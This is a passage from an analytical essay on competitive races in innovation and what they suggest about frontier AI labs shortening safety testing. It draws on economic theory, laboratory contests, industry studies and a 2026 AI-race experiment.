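A weak correlation doesn't rule out racing either. In Vickers's race, the labs' efforts move in opposite directions when one takes the lead and rise together when the other catches up, so the average correlation could be close to zero even though each lab responds to the other. Cockburn and Henderson's result is strong evidence against a race in which everyone speeds up when anyone does, but weaker evidence against one in which a firm's effort depends on its position. It would help to know what each firm did immediately after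 a rival's success or failure.

The two industries may also simply differ. A better disk drive can replace an older one in almost any computer, while several drugs for one disease can sell side by side because patients respond differently. A firm that loses a drug race may therefore lose less than one that loses a disk drive race.

How much competitors can see of each other's progress probably matters too. Lemus and Marshall (2021) studied online prediction contests, in which a public leaderboard shows everyone's current score, and found that leaderboards improved results on average. This is hard to reconcile with models in which everyone who is behind drops out after quickly learning their position, although those models assume a minimum outlay that most people in an online contest don't face.

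### Spending more than the equilibrium

Laboratory contests test the equilibrium formulas most directly, because the experimenter sets the prize and the rules and sees everyone's spending. With two people, a prize of 100 and $r=1$, each spends 25 in equilibrium. In their 2015 survey of such experiments, Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta report that people commonly spend more than the equilibrium amount.

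Several explanations are possible, and they lead to different forecasts. People may enjoy winning for its own sake. If winning feels like an extra 40 on top of a prize of 100, each person competes as if the prize were 140 and spends 35. Doubling the money prize then raises spending to 60, an increase of 71%. A model fitted to the money alone would predict an increase of 100%.

People may also make mistakes. When the best choice is 25 and any amount from 0 to 100 is possible, there is more room to err upwards than downwards, so random errors raise the average. This overspending should shrink as people gain experience, and it might shrink further in a company where directors and lenders review large decisions.

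If two labs each spent 40% more than the equilibrium predicts, and progress grew with the square root of spending, each would make 18% more progress than predicted. The model would therefore underestimate the speed of the race by much less than it underestimated spending. In general, diminishing returns make errors in predicted effort matter less for the predicted arrival date.

It's hard to say whether AI labs overspend in this sense, because founders may want things that revenue forecasts leave out, such as being remembered for building the first superhuman AI. An economist could count the money spent on that goal as overspending or add the goal's value to $V$. But if the economist adds whatever amount makes the model fit, no level of spending could contradict the model.

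### An experimental AI race

Most of these experiments involve a single decision and no danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, adds repeated choices and risk. It names Zizzo's 2002 patent-race experiment as one of the few earlier laboratory studies of a repeated race.

Online participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and gave it a larger immediate reward. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback rose with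 the fraction of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The table shows what each player would expect to earn, calculated from these rules.

| Maximum risk | Both always choose safe | Both always choose unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 |

At the lowest maximum risk, 10%, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so the race isn't a prisoner's dilemma. At 60%, it resembles one. When players are limited to four simple strategies, both always choose unsafe in equilibrium at a maximum risk of 10% or 60%. At 90%, both start with a safe choice and copy each other, so neither ever chooses unsafe.

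This gives a sharp prediction, which the data contradict. The researchers had announced in advance that they expected more caution at 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference, and participants often chose unsafe even at 90%. They had also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured separately, to predict their choices, but it did not.

The result in the paper's title comes from a further search of the data, which covered 338 participants in 172 pairs and 2,888 decisions after the first round. The clearest pattern was that players responded to their opponents' choices. When the two players were level and a player's last choice had been safe, the odds that the player would choose unsafe next were about 1.8 or 1.9 times as high if the opponent had chosen unsafe.

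The effect of falling behind is less certain. When both players had just chosen safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant in one version of the full analysis ($p=0.048$) and not significant in the other ($p=0.11$), which left out the player's first-round choice. When a player had just chosen unsafe and the opponent safe, the estimates imply that being further ahead slightly raised the odds of another unsafe choice. The title therefore overstates the evidence from this experiment. However, the paper also cites other experiments in which people took more risk when their chance of winning was low, so this experiment is not the only support for the general idea.

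These patterns may not be causal either. Each choice depends on the race so far, so an opponent who has just chosen unsafe may have been provoked several rounds earlier. No participants worked without a rival, so we also can't tell how much of the risk-taking came from competition and how much from the higher payment for unsafe choices.

### How closely these races resemble frontier AI

| Setting | Prize | View of rivals | Cost of competing | Competitors |
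|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests | Rank, a rating and sometimes cash | Live list of who has submitted | 75 minutes of concentration | Usually 15 to 20 |
| Protein structures | Scientific credit, much of it also available to the runner-up | Hidden until release | Months of laboratory work | One team or a few |
| Disk drives | Sales of a better product | Products on sale | Company research budgets | Varied as firms entered |
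| Drug discovery | Patents and sales | Partly hidden | Company research budgets | 10 large firms in the study |
| AI-race experiment | 100 points | Complete | Chance of losing one's earnings | 2 |
| Frontier AI | Growing sales and perhaps a decisive lead | Released models, but little of what is in training | Billions of dollars and a possible disaster | A few leading labs |

The programming contests provide the cleanest evidence on adding a competitor, but they resemble AI the least. Contestants couldn't buy more time or computing power, while AI labs compete largely by spending more. The comparison between kinds of problem probably carries over to AI better than the size of the effect does, and it fits the earlier point that extra labs help more in searching for a new method than in scaling up a known one. Even in such a search, researchers at AI labs read the same papers and the labs hire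 from each other, so a fourth lab may add less variety than a nineteenth programmer.

On quality, protein research is a fairly good guide to how AI labs treat ordinary testing. Both fields involve secret work, a decision about when to release and some reward for coming second. I expect AI labs that fear a rival's release to shorten their testing, even if the rival turns out not to be close. But a poor protein structure can be replaced for \$120,000, so the study can't show whether scientists would still skip checks if a mistake could ruin them and everyone else.

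Disk drives are the closest match to AI in how the market works, because firms release successive generations of products and rivals can examine them. If Lerner's pattern holds in AI, labs that are behind should push the frontier forward more often than the leader does. Frequent changes at the top of the leaderboards are not enough to show this, because with three equally matched labs, one of the two that are behind would produce the next leading model two times in three by chance. An analyst would need to find a higher rate than that after also counting the leader's improvements on its own best model.

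The AI-race experiment uses a fitting scenario, but its stakes are tiny. Its participants acted alone and decided quickly, whereas a lab's choices pass through managers, engineers and lawyers. Its most reliable finding is about how participants responded when they saw a rival take risks, but labs see much less of each other's safety work than the participants saw of each other's choices. Labs may respond to what they suspect instead. If they do copy each other in this way, showing rivals that a model has had a full set of tests could make them more careful, but only if they believe it.

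None of these settings includes a disaster that would harm every competitor at once. In the experiment, a player's setback did not harm the opponent. The prediction that rivals will stop when the shared danger becomes high enough therefore remains almost untested, and small-stakes experiments may never test it well. Labs' ordinary caution would be easier to study. Researchers could compare how long a lab tests its finished models when a rival is about to release one and when no release is expected. Labs have the dates needed for this comparison but would have to publish them.
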